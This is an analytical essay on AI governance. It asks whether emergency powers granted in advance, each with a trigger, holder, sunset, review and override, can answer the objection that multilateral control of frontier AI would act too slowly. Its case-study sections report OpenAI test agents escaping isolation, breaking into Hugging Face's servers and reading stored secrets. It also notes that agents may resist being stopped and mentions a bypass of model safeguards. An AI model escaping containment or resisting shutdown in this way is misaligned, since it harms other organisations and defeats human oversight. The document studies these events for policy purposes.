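# Pre-authorized emergency powers as an answer to the speed objection in frontier AI governance

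## What the speed objection says and what a pre-authorized emergency power is

A pre-authorized emergency power is one that a large decision-making body grants in advance to a small office, which may use it once a stated danger arises. Legislatures, for example, have authorized central banks to lend to sound but cash-short banks in a panic, and states have authorized the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare international health emergencies. In AI governance, such powers are a proposed answer to the speed objection, the claim that the response to a crisis will be dangerously slow if many countries share control over the most advanced AI.

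### Frontier AI and decision rights

General-purpose AI means models and systems that can do many kinds of task. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, which is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Partly because this boundary moves as the technology improves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold for computing power.

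Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but the risks reach everyone else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains why other governments cannot easily address these risks through domestic regulation. A model acquires its dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, during training, and every product that runs on the model inherits them. A government elsewhere can regulate the banks and hospitals that use these products, but it cannot license or tax the company that trained the model.

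Decision rights over frontier AI would give such a government a recognised say in what developers may do, must stop and must change. A share of the benefits, such as cheap access to the models or a return on investment, would not give it that say, and neither would attending the discussions. During the Manhattan Project, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of the decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recalls this history and forecasts a similar US-led AI project, in which allies are notified or consulted but have no explicit decision-making rights.

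One argument for spreading decision rights widely is fairness. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists as one of the field's problems that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have no real influence over the rules. Another argument is the fear of domination. The research organisation Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), wants no single country to end up controlling superintelligence, because that country could become a world dictatorship. Exclusion also tends to last. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when advanced economies dominated the bodies that wrote the new rules and poorer countries also hit by the crisis had little say.

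### The objection and the reply

People who raise the speed objection accept much of this but worry about delay. A dangerous model or a runaway AI agent might do its damage within hours or days, while an assembly of many states has to convene, argue and vote, and may have members who can block the result. These critics conclude that a few governments should keep the decisions that cannot wait.

Versions of this view appear in quite different proposals. Forethought's plan for a joint project to build AGI (roughly, AI that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people) gives the United States 52% of the votes, partly for "swifter decision-making". Forethought concedes that the small founding group is unjust to most of the world's population. Researchers at Chatham House are much friendlier to international action. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), they recommend drafting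 treaties before a crisis, but they also expect open multilateral dialogue to be "too slow-moving to be useful" in an AI emergency.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a narrower argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty starts with a governing council of two members, the United States and China, because, they argue, an agreement responds best when few parties have to consent to modify it. This argument is about changing rules, and the reply to the speed objection depends on distinguishing that from acting under rules that already exist.

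According to the reply, the many countries can vote before the crisis instead of during it. The wide body (the assembly, legislature or treaty membership) decides in advance what counts as an emergency and what officials may then do. When an emergency occurs, a standing authority, meaning a small office or board set up beforehand, acts at once. The wide body keeps the right to review and cancel what the authority did.

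### What delegation speeds up

How much time this saves depends on where the time goes. Response time has three parts:

response time = time to detect the danger + time to decide what to do + time to carry the decision out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to notice, some agency has to be responsible for responding, and that agency needs the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down.

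Delegation directly shortens only the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection takes four days, a vote of the members takes ten and the shutdown takes one, for a total of fifteen days. An authority that can decide in an hour cuts the total to about five days. If the members could vote in one day, the total without delegation would be six days, and delegation would save less than one.

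Detection can be the slow part. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing and meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Of these, 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Reporting rules can add to the delay. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues found that under California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. An emergency authority that relied on those reports would learn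 of the escape only after it had caused harm.

Execution also has limits, which Perez compares to a train's stopping distance because physics sets it and no rule can shorten it. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found that in about 80% nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually could have intervened but nobody had clear authority. For robots, vehicles and autonomous agents, the technical means to stop them were mostly missing. An emergency power supplies authority, so on this evidence it would help most with the first group, but the crises that the speed objection is about look more like the second. The incidents are mostly everyday harms, though, and may be a poor guide to a frontier emergency.

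The wide body can also address the other delays, but it needs other rules for that, such as a duty on developers to report early or Perez's proposed duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it.

### The seven parts of an emergency power

Any pre-authorized emergency power has seven parts, and a fire officer's power to evacuate a building shows all of them. The city in the table is imaginary, and real fire codes differ in the details.

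| Part | What the rules must settle | The fire officer |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Who gives the power | The city council passes a fire ordinance |
| Holder | Who may use it | The senior fire officer on duty |
| Trigger | What must be true first | The officer has reasonable grounds to think that fire, smoke or gas threatens the people inside |
| Permitted actions | What the holder may do | The officer may order everyone out, cut the gas and electricity and keep the doors shut, but may not seize property or fine the owner |
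| Sunset | When the measure lapses | The order ends after 48 hours unless a building inspector renews it |
| Review | Who examines the decision | The officer files a written report, and the owner may challenge the order in court |
| Override | How the grantor can cancel or change the measure | The council may lift the order by a vote |

Sunset, review and override are easy to confuse. A sunset takes effect without anyone acting, which matters if the council is busy, divided or afraid of the fire department. Review checks whether the officer followed the ordinance. Override doesn't require a finding of fault, so the council can end a lawful evacuation because it thinks the shopkeepers have lost enough.

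The parts also compensate for one another. A council that gives its officer a vague trigger can limit the damage by keeping the permitted actions few and the sunset short. If the officer may take drastic action, the council will want a tighter trigger, and then has to accept that the officer will sometimes have to wait for proof before acting.

For AI, the grantor might be a parliament or the members of a treaty, and the holder an inspectorate or a safety institute. The permitted actions Chatham House suggests for national governments are demanding data quickly, temporarily restricting how a system operates and opening international crisis channels. Existing law rarely includes more than one or two of the seven parts in the table. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements to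 stop a system. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or similar, which is a permitted action, but leaves open who may order a suspension (the holder) and on what evidence (the trigger).

### Three designs that are easy to mistake for it

A government can also improvise a power during a crisis. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the company received a US directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and full access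 did not return until 1 July. Perez notes that the government neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

The June order showed that a single government can improvise quickly, but it had no trigger, end date or route of appeal that outsiders could inspect. Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial stake, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases and asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A body of many states would have to negotiate its emergency power during the crisis unless that power had been granted earlier. Advance authorization would therefore make such a body faster as well as adding rules, whereas for a single government it mainly adds rules.

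Fully automatic rules, at the other extreme, remove the human decision. A sprinkler opens at a set temperature, even if the heat comes from a nearby heater, whereas a fire officer can check whether there is a fire before acting. Some AI safeguards work like the sprinkler. For example, the "circuit breakers" that Chatham House describes divert a model as soon as its output meets certain conditions. Under a pre-authorized power, the trigger permits action, but a person still decides whether to act. The two approaches can be combined. Chatham House proposes that a government's contingency powers switch on automatically under defined conditions and that officials choose how to use them.

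A permanent transfer of authority has no trigger and no sunset. The council would make such a transfer if it put the fire officer in charge of the building permanently, not only during fires. Forethought's plan leans toward a permanent transfer, although its draft treaty is formally interim. The United States would run the project day to day, and Forethought says other countries would have meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions. Under a pre-authorized emergency power, the wide body governs on ordinary days, and the small authority governs only in an emergency and for a limited time.

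### Where the positions part

The reply to the speed objection needs a tolerable answer to each of five questions, and people disagree about all of them.

1. Do standing authorities act in time? Having a power is no guarantee of using it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and was caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, Perez recounts, and none of them pressed the marked stop button that every one of them was entitled to press. He died ten days later. An office with a named person on duty ought to do better, but officials can hesitate too, especially if they expect the blame for a false alarm.
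2. Do companies and states obey? The WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020 but had no means of enforcement, and Chatham House describes national governments going their own ways. With AI there is a further difficulty, because a capable agent may itself work against the attempt to stop it.
3. Can anyone write the trigger beforehand? The wide body has to describe a danger that it may never have seen. If the trigger requires proven harm, the authority starts late, and if it rests on suspicion, almost anything might qualify.
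4. Can the wide body take the power back? Sunsets and overrides are only words in a treaty if the members cannot muster a majority against the authority, or if a renewal goes through every time as a matter of routine.
5. Would powerful states accept such an authority at all? The United States and China host most of the companies that it would need to stop. Schwab and colleagues report the view of the analyst Anton Leicht that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over its own AI development as a strategic imperative.

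## The case for leaving fast decisions to a few governments

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would leave urgent decisions to one government or a few allies. Their supporters worry that a large group would deliberate too long, that a single member could block it, that secrets would leak, and that AI may move faster than any assembly can. Two events in the summer of 2026, a US order against an AI company and a break-in by AI agents, show how far these worries are justified.

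### Who would decide

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most nationally minded proposal. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They call superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, "inescapably a matter of national security". Because no central authority protects states from one another, each must protect itself. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive AI weapon might have little time to respond, and fear of this could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes".

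Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would have to expect sabotage from its rivals, which might secretly degrade its training runs or, in the extreme case, strike its data centres. They want states to prepare by telling one another which steps they would take and by making data centres more transparent. But each state would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far and could act without anyone's consent, so the decision could be about as fast as a political decision can be.

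*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow a rival's progress but not stop it permanently, and that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became hard to disrupt by cyberattack, the threat of missile strikes would be the only deterrent left. If a state misread its rival's intentions, nobody could overrule its decision to strike.

Forethought leans toward a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It expects a coalition to be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and to make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. It also expects the coalition to be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* would give each member a fixed share of the votes. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about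 their sovereignty, but no decision rights.

Forethought holds this view tentatively. It describes most of the series as work in progress, from a line of research it does not currently plan to continue.

### Deliberation, vetoes, secrecy and pace

Deliberation takes time because officials have to brief every member government, and each government has to consult at home before committing. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists "worse decision-making and bureaucracy" among the main hesitations about the small coalition that Forethought favours. A body with 100 members would presumably be worse on both counts.

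A veto is a different problem, because more time doesn't necessarily solve it. Suppose 50 states must all agree, and each has a 2% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With two states it is 96%. Real governments vote in blocs, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who expect to need unanimity want few members. Forethought counts lower exposure to deadlock in the UN Security Council as an advantage of its coalition. But the problem comes as much from the voting rule as from the size of the group. Fifty states deciding by majority would pass the same measure almost every time, and two states that each have a veto can still block one another indefinitely.

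Forethought says that more participants could make information security harder. In an AI emergency, the evidence itself may be dangerous. An attacker could use a report on how to get around a model's safeguards, for instance, so an official who sends it to 100 governments before a vote has to trust every one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues count insider threats and ideologically motivated leaks among the hard parts of information security. The members could vote on a summary instead, but they would then have to rely largely on other people's judgment of the danger.

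The last worry is that AI agents don't sleep and many copies can work at once. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 events in the log of the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI of its own to analyse them in hours instead of the usual days. This is probably the strongest ground for the speed objection, but it also counts against small groups, because two presidents who need a day to agree are too slow for an attack that takes an hour.

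### How much a delay can cost

An invented example shows when the difference between a fast and a slow decision matters. Suppose that a harmful AI agent is spreading from computer to computer and that the number of affected systems doubles at a steady rate. If N₀ systems are affected at the moment of detection, the number after t hours is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in hours. The table gives the multiple of the starting number that a response would meet.

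| Response takes effect after | Doubling every 12 hours | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 1.07 |
| 72 hours | 64 | 1.23 |

If an agent starts on 1,000 systems and that number doubles every 12 hours, an authority that acts within 90 minutes faces about 1,090 affected systems, while an assembly that needs three days faces 64,000. If the number doubles only every 10 days, the assembly faces about 1,230, so its delay makes little difference. If it doubles every hour, even a government that acts in a day is too late, because 24 doublings multiply the starting number by almost 17 million, and the agent would have run out of computers to infect long before then. Only an automatic safeguard, or someone already watching, could stop it in time.

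The case for a few governments therefore depends on crises that fall between these extremes, moving too fast for an assembly but slowly enough for a president or a minister. Nobody knows how many AI emergencies would fall in that range. Late detection can also matter more than the speed of any later response. An agent whose copies double every 12 hours will have multiplied 4,096-fold if it goes unnoticed for six days.

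### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in is the best-documented case so far of AI agents acting faster than the people responsible for them. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the timing of Hugging Face's response comes from Hugging Face's own disclosure.

| Event | Date in July 2026 | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reach the public internet from a test environment | 8 | 0 |
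| They compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 | 3 to 5 |
| Hugging Face discloses that it has detected and contained an intrusion that week | 16 | 8 |
| OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems | 19 | 11 |
| OpenAI connects this with the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins containment | 20 | 12 |
| OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 21 | 13 |

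The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they also got into four accounts on four publicly available services. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

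The consequences for OpenAI went on for weeks. In late August it was still pausing some of its work on models and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that two members of Congress had also cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

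Supporters of the speed objection can fairly point out that within the first five days, the agents went from a test environment to another company's production systems, faster than most international bodies can call a meeting. But slow decisions were a small part of the delay at OpenAI, where detection took 11 days and the first containment measures followed within about a day. Carrying out the shutdown took longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July but was still finding and shutting down another version from the same family on 29 July.

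OpenAI also had earlier chances to respond. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a further alert, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. The people on call were a small group close to the evidence, and they had no foreign government to consult. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

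No government stopped the agents either. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the two companies detected and contained it. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can move quickly, but it does little to show that a few governments would have caught them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, is better evidence of what a single government can do. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events from the accounts of people on both sides. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the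 model.

According to an unnamed source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same account from a source familiar with the company. Anthropic's public statement does not mention the deadline and gives only the written order's arrival time, 5:21 p.m. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

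If the sources are right, the 90 minutes were a demand, not the response time. The shutdown came about nine hours after the call and roughly a day after Amazon's warning. In the doubling example, the number of affected systems grows to four times its starting value in a day, compared with 1.09 times in 90 minutes. A day is still very fast for a government, and most assemblies could not match it.

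Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the order. It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Perez wrote that the government had not stated its legal basis, but Lutnick did cite two grounds in the letter, which became public when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets them out:

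- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick could act within a day partly because Congress had already delegated powers to his department in the 2018 act, eight years before Fable 5 existed. Congress had delegated them for exports in general, not for an AI emergency. He also moved faster by consulting fewer people within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences,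 but an is-informed letter does not need their formal sign-off.

The government had stopped the models in about a day, but it took 18 days to lift the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms the date. During those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests.

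The order worked quickly because Anthropic is an American company under US jurisdiction, ran the models on computers it could control, and obeyed. Lutnick could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded, or given orders to a Chinese developer. A small coalition without jurisdiction over Anthropic would have had to ask Washington to act.

It is also unclear whether acting quickly prevented any harm. Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer, found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration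 had issued the order reluctantly. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If Anthropic is right, the government responded to a false alarm, and a very large number of people lost access to the models for more than two weeks as a result.

### Objections to an improvised power

Lawyers doubted that the export rules covered what Lutnick had done. A Fable 5 user sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model itself. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which the export-control bureau did not treat remote access to software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's apparent reading of the rules a considerable stretch. It also notes that Lutnick invoked a rule about military intelligence in certain countries to restrict foreign nationals from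 all countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

Others objected to the procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had followed the public notice process in the 2018 act, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would count as grounds for lifting the order, and who would decide. They were asking about the trigger, the review and the conditions of release after the department had already acted.

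Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that one-off private directives leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. The problem is practical as well as legal, because other developers could not tell from a private letter which findings would get their own models withdrawn. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared the order would make AI companies less open with the government. If he is right, the fast, unexplained decision in June could slow the detection of the next danger.

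Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, and that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use if they did not cooperate voluntarily before a release. Discretion over these tools can help an official deal with an unfamiliar threat, but it also leaves companies unsure what to expect and gives Congress little to check a decision against.

Foreign users had even less recourse. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened some allies' cyber defences. When the US government first relaxed the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations, while partners abroad had to wait. Édouard Philippe, a former French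 prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

These governments had no vote on the order and no formal way to contest it. The US has withdrawn it, but Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic made those commitments to the US government, so a hospital in Britain could lose the model again over a dispute that does not involve Britain.

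## The case for agreeing emergency powers in advance

The reply to the speed objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A wide body deliberates slowly.
2. It can do most of its deliberating before a crisis.
3. Members keep real decision rights if they write the mandate, appoint whoever holds the power and vote on renewals, even though they don't vote during the crisis itself.
4. Many countries can therefore share decision rights over frontier AI and still respond quickly.

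Critics accept that wide bodies are slow, since that is their objection. But they can doubt that anyone can deliberate about a danger nobody has imagined, and they can question the value of a vote held after officials have acted. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that voting takes up much of the response time.

### Why a large group might agree to a faster rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why large groups decide slowly and why their members might accept a faster rule. The central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, follows one member of a group who is choosing how many votes a decision should need. The member wants the lowest total of two costs:

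total cost = C(k) + D(k)

Here k is the number of members who have to agree. C is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against the member's interests. C falls as k rises and reaches zero under unanimity, because the member can then block anything harmful. D is the time, effort and bargaining that reaching decisions requires of the member, and it rises with k.

D, the time and effort needed to reach agreement, rises most steeply near unanimity. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much in return for their vote, the others can seek someone else's. Under unanimity they need every vote, so each member can hold out for the whole gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock thought that D might then approach infinity in a large group.

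Their model leaves out time, but in a crisis delay adds to the cost of deciding, because the danger grows while the members argue. The table uses invented figures for a body of 100 members and assumes that the cost of deciding is four times as high in an emergency as usual. In the last column, the mandate also restricts what anyone may do in the group's name, which is assumed to cut the expected harm to a quarter.

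| Votes needed | Harm from others' decisions | Cost of deciding | Total, ordinary business | Total, emergency | Total, emergency with a narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| 26 | 60 | 5 | 65 | 80 | 35 |
| 51 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 84 | 57 |
| 67 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 85 |
| 90 | 4 | 45 | 49 | 184 | 181 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |

For ordinary business, the rule with the smallest total loss is a two-thirds majority. In an emergency it is 26 votes, and with a narrow mandate it is one person acting alone. Other figures would give other rules, but greater losses from delay always favour fewer votes, as does a lower risk of harm.

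Buchanan and Tullock expect people to accept decision rules that require fewer people to agree where institutions limit the harm a collective decision can do. They also distinguish between letting any member act for the group and appointing one person to do so. A town with a road commissioner will cost the average taxpayer less than a town where any resident can order repairs. The deterrence plan of Hendrycks and colleagues is close to letting any resident order repairs, because each state decides for itself when to sabotage a rival's AI project.

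A group can use a slow vote to adopt a rule that allows fast decisions later. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that members may agree unanimously to let later decisions pass without unanimity. Each member expects to win some of those decisions and lose others, and the time and effort saved on bargaining can outweigh the losses. They compare the members to players who settle the rules of a game before knowing which rules will favour them.

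The comparison is shaky for frontier AI because some countries already know how the emergency powers would affect them. The United States and China know that their companies would receive most of the orders, and most other countries know that theirs would not. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance where one predictable coalition starts with a clear advantage.

This damages the argument more for some powers than for others. A power to halt the largest training runs would always affect the same few companies. Agreement should be easier on a power to make any cloud provider shut down a runaway agent, because it could affect companies in dozens of countries and nobody knows in advance whose hospitals the agent would hit.

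In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock observe that dictatorship takes the least time and effort to reach a decision, if nothing else matters. But they argue that nobody would rationally hand important authority to a single decision-maker whose choices might harm them. They expect people to insist on something close to unanimity when a decision could confiscate their property. Read strictly, their argument would rule out any strong emergency authority.

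Supporters of delegation can answer that a short, reversible measure does much less harm than a confiscation. A company loses three days of business if an authority pauses its model for 72 hours, but it loses the model itself if the authority orders it to delete the weights. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, the members could delegate the power to pause a model but should keep the power to order its deletion.

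### Deliberating before the crisis

Elaine Scarry, a professor of aesthetics at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can do their thinking before an emergency and build it into procedures. This is her reply to governments, which often claim that an emergency leaves no time to think. She told David Johnson of *Boston Review* that an emergency surgeon may have to invent one step on the spot but has mentally rehearsed the other nine.

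*Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) describes several of Scarry's examples of emergency preparation. In Saskatchewan, communities sign mutual aid contracts that specify who will bring which tool to a flood or fire, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and nobody a rope. Swiss law requires citizens to build a fallout shelter at home or pay for a place in a public one. The Swiss voted in 2003 to keep that requirement, so a very broad group of people debated and decided how to respond to a nuclear attack when none was under way.

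*In Case of Emergency* (2009), by the legal scholar Stephen Holmes, makes a similar case using examples from hospitals. Holmes recalls two nurses who prepared a blood transfusion for his daughter while she was in a coma. One read the blood type from the bag and the other from the chart, and then they swapped and read both again. They followed this routine though time was short, because a mistake could have killed her. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist. Such rules reduce errors, and they also save time because staff don't have to work out who does what.

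Nurses see the same problems again and again, but an AI emergency might be unlike anything that came before it. Holmes considers this objection in connection with terrorism after 2001. He replies that people under pressure fail in the same ways even when the threat is new. They freeze, panic or fixate on one danger and miss another, and they are reluctant to admit mistakes. Rules can guard against these failures whatever the threat.

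Holmes's argument is a good reason to settle in advance who decides, whom they must consult and when someone else will check the decision. A mandate can name a duty officer and require a second technical opinion without predicting the danger. The argument is a weaker reason to settle what the officer should do, because no rule written years earlier can establish whether cutting off a particular model would do more harm than good.

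Some preparation for AI already follows this pattern. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has adopted a similar framework for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes adding tests for dangerous capabilities to the first two phases, with thresholds and safety measures that developers would plan beforehand.

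For an emergency authority to act at once, its members have to both write the text and consent to it before the crisis. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration. The text was ready years before states had the political will to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Having the text ready saved them drafting time, but they still had to agree to it.

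Wide consultation may even speed up the response. Honig repeats Scarry's observation that the secret plans to evacuate the US president in a nuclear war depend on drivers making way for him on a crowded road, though nobody has asked or trained them to. An AI authority would also depend on outsiders, such as engineers at cloud companies and regulators in other countries. If those people have helped to write and rehearse the procedure, they will probably carry out an order faster than if they first hear of it during the emergency.

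Scarry's argument does not fully support a standing authority, though, because she wants to spread the ability to act among many people and distrusts governments that use emergencies to concentrate it. In an excerpt from her book published by Amnesty International USA, she recalls that after Indira Gandhi's government suspended the right of assembly across India in June 1975, children in a hill town 2,000 kilometres from Delhi could no longer walk to school two by two.

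According to Times Higher Education's review, Scarry approves of routine in resuscitation but thinks people bypass reflection when they extend routine to strategic decisions about war. An order to disable another country's AI system may be closer to an act of war than to first aid. Her argument therefore supports limited, rehearsed steps by people who helped plan them, but gives little support to an office with wide discretion.

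### Keeping control without a vote in the crisis

Members who have no vote when an emergency power is used can still influence its use by setting the conditions that trigger it, choosing who holds it and deciding whether a measure continues. Article 24 of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council acts promptly on behalf of all members, rests on a similar idea. Whether this influence amounts to a decision right depends largely on whether the holder of the power expects members to exercise it.

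The economist Susanne Lohmann analysed that expectation in a 1992 model of central banks. A government is tempted to raise employment with surprise inflation, but the public learns to expect the inflation and the gain disappears. The government can solve this problem by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker also does too little in a severe recession.

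Lohmann's solution is to let the government override the banker, but with a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts freely. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker moves policy close enough to what the government wants to avoid being overridden.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the government's loss is the square of the gap between the stimulus it wants and the stimulus it gets, and an override adds 9 to its loss. The government will accept a gap of up to 3, because 3² = 9, and will use the override if the gap is larger.

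- After a small shock, the government wants a stimulus of 4 and the banker wants 2. The gap costs the government only 4, so it leaves the banker alone.
- After a large shock, the government wants 12 and the banker wants 6. That gap would cost 36, so the government would rather pay 9 to override. The banker therefore sets the stimulus at 9, and the government has no reason to step in.

The threat of an override moved the policy halfway from the banker's choice to the government's. Because nobody had ever used the override, an observer might wrongly conclude that the government had lost control.

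For AI, the wide body would play the role of the government, and the standing authority would play the role of the banker. The wide body's members could lift an order, but only by calling a special session and publicly contradicting their own experts. If overriding were too easy, powerful members would try to reverse every inconvenient order, and if it were too hard, the authority could ignore the members. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes overriding very easy, since any single council member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions.

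An assembly also cannot override at once, as Lohmann's government can. If members need 30 days to vote, they cannot cancel a 72-hour pause before it ends or restore weights that a company has deleted on the authority's orders. The threat of an override therefore restrains the authority mainly in measures that last longer than a vote takes. For shorter measures, members have to rely on the limits they wrote into the mandate and on their choice of officials.

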